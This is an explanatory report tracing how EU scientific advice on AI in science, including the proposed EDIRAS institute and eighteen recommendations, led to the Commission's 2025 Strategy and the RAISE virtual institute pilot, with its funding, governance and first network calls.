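# How the European Commission acted on scientific advice about AI in science: the AI in Science Strategy and RAISE

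## What did the scientific advisers recommend in 2024?

The European Commission, the executive of the European Union, proposes EU laws, runs EU programmes and distributes a large share of the EU's research money. By 2023 a general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, was in preparation, but the Commission had no policy on how scientists, from biologists to historians, should take up AI in their work. That July it asked its scientific advisers for help. They replied in April 2024, and their central proposal was a new European institute. Eighteen months later the Commission adopted a European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science and announced RAISE, a "virtual institute" for the same purpose.

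Such advice can become EU policy in several ways. The Commission can publish a Communication, a document that sets out its plans but is not legally binding. It can fund a measure through Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme for 2021 to 2027. A measure meant to last beyond 2027 needs a place in the EU's next long-term budget (formally the Multiannual Financial Framework), which sets spending limits for the seven years from 2028 to 2034.

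### How the Commission gets its advice

The Commission obtains independent scientific advice through its Scientific Advice Mechanism. In this mechanism, SAPEA (Science Advice for Policy by European Academies), a consortium of academy networks, reviews the evidence. The Chief Scientific Advisors, a group of seven researchers in 2024, then write policy recommendations and publish them as a Scientific Opinion.

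The process began in July 2023, when Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice-president of the Commission and acting commissioner for research, asked how the Commission could "accelerate a responsible uptake of AI in science". In a scoping paper, Commission staff split the question into four parts: what AI could do for scientific productivity, how it changes the way science works, how it affects researchers' training and careers, and what the Commission should do.

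SAPEA chose a working group of six experts from 172 nominations. Between October 2023 and January 2024, they reviewed the literature with help from information specialists at Cardiff University and held three expert workshops. The resulting report, *Successful and timely uptake of artificial intelligence in science in the EU* (2024), is a rapid review because the deadline left no time for a full systematic one. The group did not systematically check the studies it cited for sponsorship or conflicts of interest. Four outside reviewers read the draft anonymously, and three found that it answered the questions satisfactorily. SAPEA discloses that Horizon Europe funds the consortium, so the experts' independence is limited to what they write.

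The Group of Chief Scientific Advisors' own document, *Successful and timely uptake of Artificial Intelligence in science in the EU* (2024), has the same title as SAPEA's review. Nicole Grobert (a nanomaterials scientist and the group's chair), Alberto Melloni (a historian of Christianity) and Maarja Kruusmaa (a roboticist) prepared it, and all seven advisers endorsed it. It is dated 27 March 2024. On 15 April the advisers gave it, with SAPEA's review, to Vestager and Iliana Ivanova, who was by then the commissioner for research.

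The Commission does not have to follow such an Opinion, and the opening pages carry a notice that it should not be taken as the Commission's official position. The advisers meant it to guide a strategy that the Commission had not yet written. By their count, the EU had already put more than €1.7 billion into over 1,000 research projects that studied or used AI, but had no dedicated policy to connect them.

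### The diagnosis, and how firm it was

SAPEA sorted its main findings by how much evidence supported them. "Little uncertainty" meant there was a large body of evidence and systematic analyses. "Some uncertainty" meant there was some evidence, but doubts remained. "High uncertainty" meant there was little evidence and no systematic analysis.

The finding that AI is concentrated in a few companies was among the best supported. Until 2014, universities released most of the significant machine-learning systems. In 2022, companies released 32 and universities three. In 2021, the average industrial model was 29 times the size of the average academic one. Industry spent an estimated $340 billion on AI that year, compared with $1.2 billion from the European Commission and $1.5 billion from US government agencies outside defence. The spending figures compare a whole industry with two public funders,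 so the count of systems is clearer evidence. SAPEA added that the largest AI infrastructures are outside Europe.

SAPEA was equally confident that public researchers have worse access to computing and funding, though its most precise figures come from North America. On Canada's national research computing platform, demand for graphics processors, the chips most used in AI, had grown 25-fold since 2013, and in recent years the platform could meet only a fifth of it. The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Both sets of figures, like those on model size and spending, come from a single article that Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson published in *Science* in 2023. The evidence for Europe was less precise. Public researchers there appeared to have good access to computing, through machines such as the Leonardo supercomputer,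 but AI groups had to share it with every other field.

This inequality also affects the quality of research. Companies do not usually publish the code and training data behind their models, so a scientist who builds a study on a commercial model cannot inspect that model, and other scientists cannot properly check the result. SAPEA also put this opacity in its firmest class, along with the poor performance of models trained on bad or unrepresentative data.

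It is much less clear how much faulty science this produces. SAPEA cited a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) in which more than 300 published papers had "data leakage". This well-documented problem happens when the way researchers collect, sample or prepare their data creates a false link between the inputs and the answer, so that the model looks more accurate than it is. But SAPEA acknowledged that nobody had systematically measured error across the scientific literature, and the claim that such papers are "everywhere" came from scientists quoted in *Nature*.

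SAPEA found little uncertainty that generative AI was adding to the strain on scientific publishing, partly by making work easier for "paper mills", companies that sell fake papers. It was just as sure that AI could not yet reliably review papers or grant applications. In one large British test, researchers trained models to predict the quality scores that experts had given to journal articles. The models never exceeded 75% accuracy in any field, and in the arts, humanities and social sciences they were about as accurate as guessing. These findings apply to the tools of 2023. SAPEA put more serious misuse, such as bioweapon development and hacking, in its middle class of uncertainty.

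The evidence was weakest for the hope behind the request, that AI makes science as a whole more productive. SAPEA reported many individual successes, including AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, but found no comprehensive study of AI's effect on the science system. In their Opinion, the advisers called AI "likely to increase productivity" but said that conclusive evidence was lacking.

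SAPEA's uncertainty grades should be read with some care, because it graded one finding differently in consecutive chapters. It reported that AI might prove useful for qualitative research in the humanities and social sciences but that no systematic evidence yet existed, and listed this under "high uncertainty" in one chapter and "little uncertainty" in the next.

### The proposed institute

SAPEA had suggested a "European AI super-centre" as one possible way forward, but acknowledged that it knew little about whether the idea would succeed and had not reviewed any evaluations of its policy options. It warned that earlier large European science projects had had mixed success, and said the Commission might first want to find out under what conditions such projects work. It also left open whether one central site or a network would be better.

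The Group of Chief Scientific Advisors recommended a publicly funded, distributed institute called EDIRAS, the European Distributed Institute for AI in Science. They noted that a large scientific project may need a single site if it depends on a single physical instrument, but that it can also be a network. They described EDIRAS as a distributed "CERN for AI in research", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and wanted it to work with existing bodies and add new nodes as needs changed. The motive, to counter a few corporations' control over AI infrastructure, is plainest in a one-page summary of the Opinion, the Scientific Advice Mechanism's *Successful and timely uptake of Artificial Intelligence in science in the EU* (2024).

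Researchers at public universities and non-profit institutes, in every discipline, would get five things from EDIRAS:

- large amounts of high-performance computing
- a sustainable cloud infrastructure
- a repository of clean, responsibly collected datasets
- access to people with expertise from different disciplines
- an advisory and skills unit, to develop standards for good research with AI and to train scientists

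Four of the five come almost unchanged from SAPEA's super-centre, and only the access to people is new. The purpose changed more. SAPEA mainly wanted to let public researchers do cutting-edge research *on* AI, and also to open the same facilities to scientists who use it. The advisers wrote about research *with* AI. They rejected a single flagship goal and asked for support especially in disciplines that seldom use AI. The two purposes call for rather different institutes, because a group that trains very large models needs a great many chips in a few places, while a historian who has never used machine learning mostly needs someone to advise them.

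Alongside EDIRAS, the advisers proposed a European AI in science council (EASC) to fund laboratories and teams in all disciplines. Its funding was to be flexible enough to respond quickly to developments abroad, nurture early ideas and help researchers new to AI. Their recommendation included no budget, host, legal form or starting date for either body.

### The eighteen recommendations

The Group of Chief Scientific Advisors arranged its recommendations under four headings and numbered them from 1.1 to 4.5. The first heading covers funding and support for research with AI.

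- 1.1: Set up EDIRAS and the AI in science council.
- 1.2: Make sure that researchers in all disciplines and member states know which AI tools and infrastructure they can use. The advisers had found that many scholars, including top AI experts, barely knew how to get access.
- 1.3: Create an EU node to monitor AI in research and report regularly on its benefits and risks. The Commission's new AI Office could help with AI in general, but the advisers wanted someone to watch science specifically.
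- 1.4: Fund "green AI", which includes measuring AI's environmental impact and supporting the greenest computing and data centres.
- 1.5: Give priority to research with major benefits for citizens. The fields named are personalised health, advanced materials, social cohesion, the European Green Deal (the EU's climate and environment programme) and Destination Earth, a project to build a digital model of the planet.
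- 1.6: Pay for AI tools made for scientific work, such as foundation models for science (large general models that scientists can adapt), AI research assistants and laboratory robotics.
- 1.7: Give researchers guidance on training, law and ethics, and tools for reporting misuse. The Commission should keep its guidelines on generative AI in research up to date, and should not add to researchers' paperwork.

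The second heading concerns the quality of AI systems and fair access to them.

- 2.1: Ensure that data are of good quality and represent Europe's people, languages and cultures. This item also contains the nearest thing to a call for energy-efficient algorithms: money for models that need little computing, and benchmarks that include carbon emissions and water use.
- 2.2: Give researchers fair access to large, high-quality datasets whatever their field, region or employer. The advisers also wanted mandatory digital watermarks to separate research data from AI-generated data.
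- 2.3: Use partnerships and new forms of public procurement to open private data to research for the public good.
- 2.4: Support "epistemic evaluation", the study of what AI can and cannot establish as knowledge in each discipline.

Under the third heading the advisers dealt with existing infrastructure and European companies.

- 3.1: Build the data, computing and code that research infrastructures already manage into EDIRAS, with EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, as the provider of computing power. The Commission should match its funding with national resources, support doctoral schools for research with AI, and consider a common policy on access for users from outside the EU.
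- 3.2: Help European companies that serve researchers, small ones included, to compete with the multinationals that harvest European research results, code and data.

The fourth heading is about people.

- 4.1: Teach AI literacy and skills in all fields and member states, partly through joint doctoral schools. Fund research on the philosophical, legal and ethical questions that AI in science raises.
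- 4.2: Support partnerships across disciplines, so that scientists notice new research frontiers in time.
- 4.3: Keep AI talent in Europe, attract more and bring back those who left, by offering important problems, good working conditions, computing and data. Pay does not come up, although SAPEA had listed higher salaries elsewhere among five causes of Europe's brain drain.
- 4.4: Judge research by quality over quantity, reward those who reproduce results or curate data, and set strict limits on AI tools in peer review and grant assessment.
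- 4.5: Use AI to bring developers, teachers and the wider community together, with attention to cultural and social differences in how people learn.

In recommendations 1.1 and 1.3, the advisers asked for new bodies, so anyone can check later whether those bodies exist. For much of the rest, they used verbs such as "support", "encourage" and "consider", which the Commission could satisfy with almost any programme in the area. The Opinion left out one of SAPEA's more concrete options, a public ranking of scientific journals by their rigour. The Scientific Advice Mechanism's one-page version, published in August 2024, kept the institute, data quality, transparent public models, scientific tools, priority fields, and AI literacy with ethics, but dropped the monitoring node and green AI.

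## How did the advice become a Commission strategy, and what changed on the way?

On 18 July 2024, three months after the Opinion came out, the idea of a European AI institute appeared in *Political Guidelines*, Ursula von der Leyen's programme for a second term as Commission president. She promised to propose a European AI Research Council that would pool Europe's resources, "similar to the approach taken with CERN". She gave it one sentence, after promises of supercomputing for start-ups and a plan for AI in industry, and did not mention the advisers there.

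The advisers responded the same day. The news site European Interest quoted their chair, Nicole Grobert, who was pleased to see the proposal "gaining traction" but wanted people to think carefully about the design. She said a distributed model would avoid "some of the pitfalls of a single monolithic entity". The advisers had compared the institute they proposed to CERN, but CERN is a laboratory in one place, which is what many AI researchers wanted.

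### One laboratory or a network

The disagreement began on the day the advisers published, when Holger Hoos, who now chairs the board of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, objected that "any moonshot effort needs a visible focal point". In *How Europe can show leadership for AI in science*, Grobert, Kruusmaa and Melloni (2024) quoted the remark and gave three reasons for a network rather than a single centre. First, researchers in every discipline need fair access to the new computing power, wherever they work. Second, a prestigious centre could draw the best people out of their universities and companies, and governments would then need other policies to compensate. Third, Britain already had a central body, the Alan Turing Institute, and its reviewers had called its centralised governance "a hindrance" because it was "not representative of the whole community".

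The British example is the weakest of the three, because the reviewers wanted a more diverse board, and a network can have an unrepresentative board too. The three advisers also conceded that they found no consensus among scientists on the question.

The fullest case for a single laboratory comes from CAIRNE. Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, trace CERN's success to six features:

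- an international treaty
- independence from industry, from individual countries and from bodies such as the Commission, with public money only
- a governing body to which each country sends one scientist and one political delegate
- large, stable funding that the treaty secures for decades
- a single physical site
- a steady exchange of scientists, who come for a time and take what they have learned back home

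They want a coalition of willing countries to do the same for AI, so that Europe stops depending on a few American technology companies.

Think tanks have added arguments about cost and security. The International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* argues that no single European government or company can afford to compete in large general-purpose models, and proposes making trustworthy AI the laboratory's core mission. According to SwissCore's summary, *CERN for AI aims to boost EU competitiveness*, the think tank also argues that the EU would gain more control over the security of advanced AI by helping to develop it than by regulating it. In the later *The RAISE trilemma*, the same think tank, by then called the Centre for Future Generations, gives a technical reason for a single organisation. Training a frontier model requires staff to manage very large computing runs and change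 course quickly, and the think tank doubts that a network alone can do this.

Hoos, Irgens and the think tank want Europe to build its own AI, and concentrating the work in one place matters more for that than for the advisers' aim of helping scientists use AI. But most of CAIRNE's six features do not depend on location. A network could also have a treaty, independence and decades of secure funding, so the Commission's choice of a distributed model does not explain why it offered none of these.

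### From research council to "resource"

In von der Leyen's second term, the promise grew into two tasks: to put forward a strategy for the uptake of AI by European scientists, and to help set up the research council. Gomez quotes this mandate for 2024 to 2029 in a set of Commission slides, *Towards a European Strategy for AI in science*. The first task is close to the question Vestager put to the advisers in 2023.

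The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), a Communication of 9 April, covers computing, data, the adoption of AI, skills and compliance with the AI Act. In it, the Commission now applied the comparison with CERN mainly to the AI Gigafactories. These are planned computing centres with more than 100,000 advanced AI chips each, at least four times as many as the best-equipped AI Factories, the smaller centres around public supercomputers. The research council appears in the opening summary with a new name in brackets, "Resource for AI Science in Europe", or RAISE, and the Commission wrote only that it "could pool resources". The plan was more definite about computing for scientists. Selected EU-funded research projects would get priority at the AI Factories, along with start-ups and small companies.

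The plan also widened RAISE's purpose. SwissCore's *How the EU plans to become an AI continent* reports that the Commission wanted a pilot phase in which RAISE would serve both "science for AI" (research that improves AI itself) and the use of AI in other sciences. The advisers had written only about the use of AI in other sciences. Adding "science for AI" brought RAISE closer to the "super-centre" that SAPEA had suggested than to the institute that the advisers had based on that suggestion.

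A day later the Commission opened a consultation, with a call for evidence and a questionnaire for researchers. The Commission's *Researchers and innovators invited to shape Europe's AI Strategy in Science* (2025) announced that the council "will take the form of" RAISE, so the form was settled before anyone replied. The call, open until 5 June, still had the old name in its title, and the UKRO's *European Commission call for evidence on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists "pave the way towards a European AI research council" among the call's aims.

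CERN itself replied, jointly with three other intergovernmental research organisations, EMBL, ESO and ILL. Their *A European Strategy for AI in science* (2025) defines AI for science as methods that let computers form hypotheses, run experiments and analyse data "with minimal human intervention". In its own *A European Strategy for AI in Science*, the research funders' association Science Europe instead asked for a human-centred, ethical and secure approach that fits existing European rules. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, then brought academics, research infrastructures and policy bodies together in Seville, according to EU Reporter's *Second AI4Science workshop* (2025).

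### The member states' lukewarm reply

The Council of the European Union, in which national ministers meet, approved its position on 23 May, while the consultation was still open. In *Towards an EU Strategy on Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025), the ministers agreed with the advisers that the EU had no dedicated policy for AI in science. They listed SAPEA's evidence review among the documents they had taken note of, but not the Opinion, which contains the recommendations.

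They also only "took note" of the AI Research Council. In the same text they "welcomed" the Living Guidelines on generative AI, so the less enthusiastic wording was probably deliberate. They told the Commission to work out the council's mission and governance with member states and to make the best use of existing structures.

Seventeen governments had commented on an earlier version, and the Council of the European Union's *Draft Council conclusions "Towards the EU strategy on AI in science"* (2025) records their remarks. Germany complained that the draft was "quite biased towards generative AI" and neglected other methods, such as the statistical prediction that energy and healthcare rely on. It proposed a paragraph on AI's many uses in science, and most of that paragraph is in the final text. Spain asked what "uptake of AI in science" meant. The phrase could refer to using AI as a research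 tool, doing research on AI, transferring technology or recruiting talent. Ministers never defined it, and the Commission later funded all four.

### What the Commission adopted

The European Commission adopted *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025) on 8 October, together with the Apply AI Strategy, a plan to spread AI in industry and public services. The science strategy's title now referred to RAISE instead of a "European AI research council".

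The reasoning also changed. The advisers had worried most about a few companies' control over the tools of science. The Commission still mentioned scientists' dependence on private providers, but it began with Europe's position against its rivals. European researchers led the world in publications that use AI until 2017, when China and the United States began to overtake them. The EU has less than 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with 75% for the United States and 15% for China.

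The table compares the advisers' recommendations with the Strategy. "Adopted" means the Commission committed to the main thing the advisers asked for, "altered" means it chose a different form or scope, and "absent" means it listed no such action.

| No. | The advisers' request | The Commission's action in the Strategy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Distributed institute for research with AI | RAISE, a virtual institute for research with AI and on AI | Altered |
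| 1.1 | Separate council to fund AI in science | None; the money comes through Horizon Europe | Absent |
| 1.2 | Tell all researchers which tools they can use | Support services at AI Factories; no general campaign | Altered |
| 1.3 | EU node to monitor AI in research, risks included | Indicators of uptake, feeding an observatory for AI in general | Altered |
| 1.4 | Fund green AI and measure its impact | None, beyond a mention of energy-efficient data centres | Absent |
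| 1.5 | Priority for fields that benefit citizens | Focus on advanced materials and biotechnology, largely for competitiveness | Altered |
| 1.6 | Pay for AI tools made for science | Funding for scientific foundation models and laboratory automation | Adopted |
| 1.7 | Guidance on law, ethics and training; tools to report misuse | Regular updates of the Living Guidelines and ethics materials; no reporting tools | Adopted |
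| 2.1 | Good data that represent Europe's people and languages | Data Labs to clean and enrich datasets; nothing on representation | Altered |
| 2.2 | Fair access to research data; mandatory watermarks | Links between Data Labs and European data repositories; no watermarks | Altered |
| 2.3 | Open private data to public research | None; a separate Data Union Strategy is to cover data from business | Absent |
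| 2.4 | Study what AI can establish as knowledge in each field | A hub to test scientific AI models | Altered |
| 3.1 | Build research infrastructures into the institute, with EuroHPC supplying computing | Computing through EuroHPC; a separate strategy for research infrastructures | Altered |
| 3.2 | Help European companies that serve researchers | Investment in start-ups, and encouragement to join research projects | Adopted |
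| 4.1 | AI skills in all fields; joint doctoral schools | Doctoral networks and a self-assessment tool for researchers' AI skills | Adopted |
| 4.2 | Partnerships across disciplines | Thematic networks that join AI experts and other scientists | Adopted |
| 4.3 | Keep, attract and bring back talent | Fellowships and mobility schemes under "Choose Europe for Science" | Adopted |
| 4.4 | Reward quality in research; limit AI in peer review | None | Absent |
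| 4.5 | Use AI to connect developers, teachers and the public | None | Absent |

Some of these judgements could go the other way, especially for 1.7 and 2.2, where the Commission accepted only half of each request. But it is still fairly clear that the Commission agreed most readily to training, talent, tools and support for companies, where it already ran programmes. It left out green AI, although ministers had asked in May for attention to AI's environmental performance. It also left out the reform of how institutions judge research, which would have cost little but depends on universities and national funders.

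### Did the funding council survive?

Times Higher Education reported in 2024 that the advisers' AI in science council would fund both the institute and researchers elsewhere. The advisers never wrote that the council should be independent of the Commission, but its name suggests that the model was the European Research Council, where scientists set the funding strategy. Von der Leyen kept the word "council" but gave it the institute's job of pooling resources, and the Commission later dropped the word too.

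In the Strategy, the European Commission promised to strengthen its role as "the main provider of European research funding for AI in science". It also promised an academic advisory board, which can give scientific guidance but has no stated power over grants. The advisers had proposed flexible, dedicated funding to strengthen the distributed institute's cohesion and visibility. The Commission also wrote that funding should be "flexible" and "agile", but it relied on Horizon Europe's ordinary calls for the pilot.

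The Commission did set a funding target, saying it would "seek to double" Horizon Europe's yearly spending on both AI overall and AI in science by 2028. In 2025 the programme was spending €1.6 billion on AI, of which about €0.7 billion went to AI in science. Doubling would bring the AI total to over €3 billion a year, according to the European Open Science Cloud (EOSC, 2025). But Horizon Europe ends in 2027, so the target depends on a successor programme whose budget the EU had not yet agreed. Even the doubled amount would be a small part of public research funding in the EU, about 90% of which comes from national governments.

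### How much influence can anyone prove?

The European Commission acknowledged the advice in two footnotes. One cites SAPEA's review for the general point that AI is changing how scientists work. In the other, the Commission wrote that the Strategy "is informed by the recommendations" of the Scientific Advice Mechanism. It did not attribute any particular action to them, and the names EDIRAS and EASC do not appear in the Strategy.

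The Commission gave other sources similar credit. Its economic case cited reports by two former Italian prime ministers, Mario Draghi's on competitiveness and Enrico Letta's on the single market. A JRC study published with the Strategy supplied much of the detail on how scientists use AI, and the complaints about access to computing came from the consultations. The Commission sometimes credited other sources for proposals the advisers had also made. It attributed the monitoring of AI in science to the Heitor report, a 2024 review of EU research policy, and the call for flexible funding to an exercise in which governments compared their national policies.

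The Commission's own staff had already argued for a tailored European policy on AI in science before the advice arrived, in a December 2023 policy brief that the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors mention.

The best evidence that the advice influenced the Commission is the form of RAISE. Von der Leyen had promised something like CERN, but the Commission produced a network open to all disciplines, as the advisers had urged. However, ministers had also pushed for using existing structures, and a central laboratory would have needed far more money, sooner. The record supports the view that the advice was one of several inputs and that the Commission sided with the advisers on location. It does not show that the Commission would have acted differently without them.

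### Ethics, evaluation and the AI Act

Four further promises concern checks on AI in science or on the Strategy itself. One is that the European Commission will ask its ethics advisory body, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, for an opinion on AI in science. This promise has no date and is missing from the list of actions at the end of the Strategy.

The JRC is to open a hub in 2027 to monitor and evaluate AI models in strategic scientific fields, in close contact with the Commission's AI Office. Its work may include a survey of how developers test scientific models, and perhaps new European measures of performance and trustworthiness. The hub would partly provide the monitoring node proposed in recommendation 1.3. But the node was meant to monitor AI's effects on research as a whole, including irreproducible results and misuse in publishing, and testing models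 will not detect most of these effects.

The third promise was to analyse, by the end of 2025, what the AI Act means for scientists. The Act does not apply to AI systems built and used solely for scientific research, so it does not cover a model that a university group creates for its own experiments. The position is less clear once members of the group found a company to sell the model, and the Commission gave the exemption's effect on such spin-offs as an example of what it would analyse.

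The Commission will report on the Strategy's implementation by the end of 2027. The next long-term budget starts in January 2028, so the report could come too late to affect how much of it goes to RAISE.

### How research bodies reacted

University groups were more positive about the plan's direction than its size. Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* (2025) reports reactions from the Copenhagen summit where the Commission launched RAISE in November 2025. Kurt Deketelaere of the League of European Research Universities called the Strategy "quite visionary" but wanted "timely and sustained funding". Jan Palmowski of the Guild of European Research-Intensive Universities accepted that this was a pilot, but asked for much more money in the full version. Thomas Jørgensen of the European University Association was more doubtful. He said that RAISE was still "a process rather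 than a structure", and that some fields need better data while others need computing power or people.

Another complaint was that the funding would come too slowly. Most of the calls belonged to Horizon Europe's programme for 2026 and 2027, so some projects might not start until 2028 or 2029. Anna Kreshuk, a machine-learning expert at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, pointed out that researchers in current projects had fixed their plans before ChatGPT existed and could hardly change them. A fund as flexible as the advisers wanted might have avoided this. The research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, accepted the criticism and said she wanted to let scientists change course mid-project.

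The Commission mostly defended RAISE's lack of a clear structure. Maria Cristina Russo, a director in its research department, said that RAISE would create no new physical institute and was about "connecting the dots" between existing scientists. She added that the United States and China were strong in AI but lacked a strategy and dedicated actions for AI in science. This appears to conflict with the Commission's own Strategy, which lists both among the countries that have launched national initiatives of this kind.

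Supporters of a central laboratory were the least satisfied. Hoos and Irgens accused the Commission of taking over the phrase "CERN for AI" and applying it to a series of supercomputers and a bundle of research grants. The Centre for Future Generations thought the Strategy was "trying to do too many things at once". It wanted the EU to choose between computing for academics, an agency that backs risky inventions, and a true frontier laboratory, though it conceded that the laboratory would be difficult within the EU's current constraints. Liviu Stirbat, who heads the Commission's unit for AI in science, partly answered the critics at the summit, saying that the Commission was "not really trying to chase the train now" and would prepare for the kinds of AI that come after large language models.

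## What is RAISE, and what has its pilot delivered?

RAISE is a collection of research grants, coordination work and promised computing time that the Commission runs under one name. The Commission launched it in Copenhagen on 3 November 2025 as a pilot for 2026 and 2027, and wants to expand it under the next long-term budget. By early December 2026 the pilot had a trial secretariat, ten expert groups, three online platforms and a first round of pledges from companies and a foundation. The research networks, which are the core of the plan, were at best just starting.

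### What a "virtual institute" is

Under the European Commission's Strategy, RAISE should pool computing power, data, talent and research funding, with contributions from the EU, its member states and private companies. The Commission says similar schemes abroad, such as the National AI Research Resource in the United States, pool only computing and data. RAISE is meant to support both AI in science and science for AI.

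Most of the research is to take place in networks of existing laboratories. For AI in science, each Thematic Network of Excellence brings together leading groups in one field. The Commission's example is materials science, where laboratories would share data in a common standard, build foundation models for the field, and use automated equipment to design and make new materials. For science for AI, the Commission plans a European Network of Frontier AI Labs. RAISE also includes doctoral networks for PhD students who use AI in their research. These are modelled on the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, the EU's main scheme for researchers' training and mobility.

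RAISE is not a legal body, because the Commission set it out in a Communication, which cannot create one. It therefore cannot employ scientists, buy computers or award grants in its own name. The Commission and its agencies award the grants, and the universities and institutes that win them employ the staff. EuroHPC, by contrast, was set up under an EU regulation and can own supercomputers and sign contracts.

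RAISE's parts are held together mostly by the wording of the grants. The Commission's call for a network in agriculture and pollution, reproduced in full in Ideal-ist's *Thematic Networks of Excellence for AI in Science*, requires winners to work closely with "central RAISE governance" and to treat the other networks as privileged partners when sharing data, results, expertise and infrastructure. This arrangement let the Commission start quickly, without a treaty or a dispute over where to put a building, but it also means that RAISE lasts only as long as its grants do.

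### Who runs it

The secretariat is a temporary project called SCIANCE. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists it as a Horizon Europe "coordination and support action", a grant for planning and networking. One of its listed tasks is to pilot the RAISE Secretariat. The European Science Foundation (ESF) in Strasbourg coordinates the project. According to ESF's *SCIANCE project kicks off*, it covers five areas: fundamental physics and astronomy, materials science, life science, earth sciences, and the social sciences and humanities. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission unveils RAISE virtual institute to drive AI breakthroughs in science* (2025) reports that the Commission's launch figures included €3 million for a coordination action of this kind.

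SCIANCE's main task is to write a research agenda that identifies long-term problems where AI could speed up discovery and sets priorities for AI methods that suit science. A roadmap for upgrading infrastructure is to accompany it. Ten working groups contribute to the agenda. Some cover a scientific field, and others cover a common concern such as computing. SCIANCE chose their members through an open call. The group described in RAISE's *Open Science & Trustworthy AI* has 15 experts, including some from Britain and Switzerland, and scheduled a workshop on the agenda for 16 October 2026. The Commission had closed its first calls for research networks six months earlier, so the agenda came too late to guide them.

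The Commission began recruiting the academic advisory board later still, inviting applications in June 2026 and accepting them until 4 September, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026). It wants 10 to 15 academics, each with a PhD and strong expertise in AI science, as set out in Global Young Academy's *The European Commission is looking for AI experts*. They will advise on research priorities, benchmarks and RAISE's governance, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission opens applications for RAISE AI research advisory board*. The Commission does not appear to have announced any members by early December.

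For the longer term, the Commission has promised a governance structure that represents AI researchers, scientists who use AI, member states and companies, including start-ups. It has not said how votes or money would be divided among them. It plans to work this out with governments, universities and industry while it develops RAISE for the budget that starts in 2028.

### Four sums that are easy to confuse

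The pilot's own budget is the smallest of the four amounts that the Commission has connected with RAISE.

| Amount | What it is for | When | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €107 million | The RAISE pilot | 2026–27 | First two network calls closed in April 2026 |
| Up to €600 million | Access to AI Gigafactories for scientists and start-ups | Under Horizon Europe, which ends in 2027 | The gigafactories are delayed |
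| €20 billion | The AI Gigafactories themselves | No firm date | Governments disagree over the next EU budget |
| Over €3 billion a year | All AI research in the EU's research programme | By 2028 | A target that depends on the next EU budget |

The Commission put the pilot at €108 million in the Strategy and €107 million at the launch a month later, a difference that probably comes from rounding. According to the European Commission's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe*, €75 million is for the thematic and doctoral networks. Over two years, the pilot comes to about €54 million a year, or roughly 3% of the €1.6 billion that Horizon Europe had for AI in 2025 and 8% of the part for AI in science. The "virtual institute" directly controls very little of the EU's AI money, though the Commission also planned other calls on AI in science for 2026 and 2027.

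The €600 million is harder to classify. The Commission marked it "RAISE pilot" in the Strategy's list of actions, although it is more than five times the pilot's stated budget. Adding the two to get a programme of over €700 million would be misleading, because the €600 million is a maximum ("up to"), start-ups are to share the access, and the money pays for time on machines that are still being planned.

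### Supercomputers now, gigafactories later

RAISE's most useful offer in the short term is probably priority access to public supercomputers. The European Commission expected the AI Factories, with their new or upgraded machines, to more than triple EuroHPC's computing capacity for AI. EuroHPC has also created an application route for computing time called "AI for Science and for Collaborative EU Projects". Selected projects that already have EU funding skip a second scientific evaluation and get priority over other requests.

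Without this priority, a team that had won a grant could still lose out on computing time in a separate competition, or get it too late. But only scientists with EU grants benefit, while the advisers had wanted computing for researchers at all public universities and non-profit institutes. A historian who wants to try machine learning on an archive but has no EU project gains nothing from the priority and may wait longer because of it. The AI Factories do offer other help, such as assistance with developing algorithms and testing large models.

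The AI Gigafactories are supposed to supply computing on a much larger scale. Through its InvestAI programme, the Commission promised to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including the €20 billion for gigafactories. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the plan for seven sites had "yet to fully take off" on 13 November 2026, the day of the summit. The sites were delayed because member states were arguing over how much the EU should spend on competitiveness between 2028 and 2034. The larger version of RAISE depends on the same negotiations.

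### The first calls

The Commission opened competitions for two thematic networks. HaDEA (2025), the EU agency for health and digital programmes, published them on 19 December 2025 and closed them on 21 April 2026. One was for materials science, with up to €15 million per project. The other was for both agriculture and environmental pollution, with a single grant of €12.8 million.

The materials call drew five proposals and the agriculture and pollution call drew six, according to Ideal-ist. The low total for the whole of Europe is weak evidence about scientists' interest, because each proposal came from a consortium of laboratories and only one of the six in agriculture and pollution could win.

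The Commission requires the winners of the agriculture and pollution call to write a research agenda for their whole field, work through a list of scientific problems with explicit targets, publish datasets and models, develop common standards and benchmarks, and run exchanges such as jointly supervised fellowships and summer schools. They should also cooperate with separate EU projects that build foundation models for the same subjects.

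At least half of a consortium's members must have a record of developing innovative AI for research. This condition is sensible for a network of excellence, but it favours groups that need the least help. Laboratories outside the consortium can get grants of up to €60,000 each. The consortium's own activities must take up at least 85% of the budget, which leaves at most €1.92 million for these grants, enough for 32 at the full amount. The advisers had asked for support especially in disciplines that seldom use AI. In this call, the small grants and the exchanges are the main way for newcomers to take part.

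The fields also differ from SCIANCE's. SCIANCE is preparing a research agenda in five areas. Only one of these, materials science, had its own network call in the first round, although pollution research overlaps with the earth sciences. The social sciences and humanities have a working group but no network. The Commission told applicants in agriculture and pollution that they were welcome to include expertise from these disciplines "as they see fit".

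Applicants were due to hear the results around the first week of August 2026. According to the timetable on Ideal-ist's page, the Commission had up to five months after the deadline to inform them, and then up to three months to sign the grants, by 21 December at the latest. CORDIS normally lists a project only after the grant is signed, so the winners may not be public until around the end of the year, and no network can have produced much research by then.

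For "science for AI", the Commission opened a separate call within Horizon Europe's programme for digital technology and industry. It also asks for a network of excellence, but on AI itself. The agriculture and pollution network is expected to cooperate with this one. The pilot also includes doctoral networks, whose results will take longer to judge because a doctorate usually takes several years.

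### What the Commission launched in Dublin

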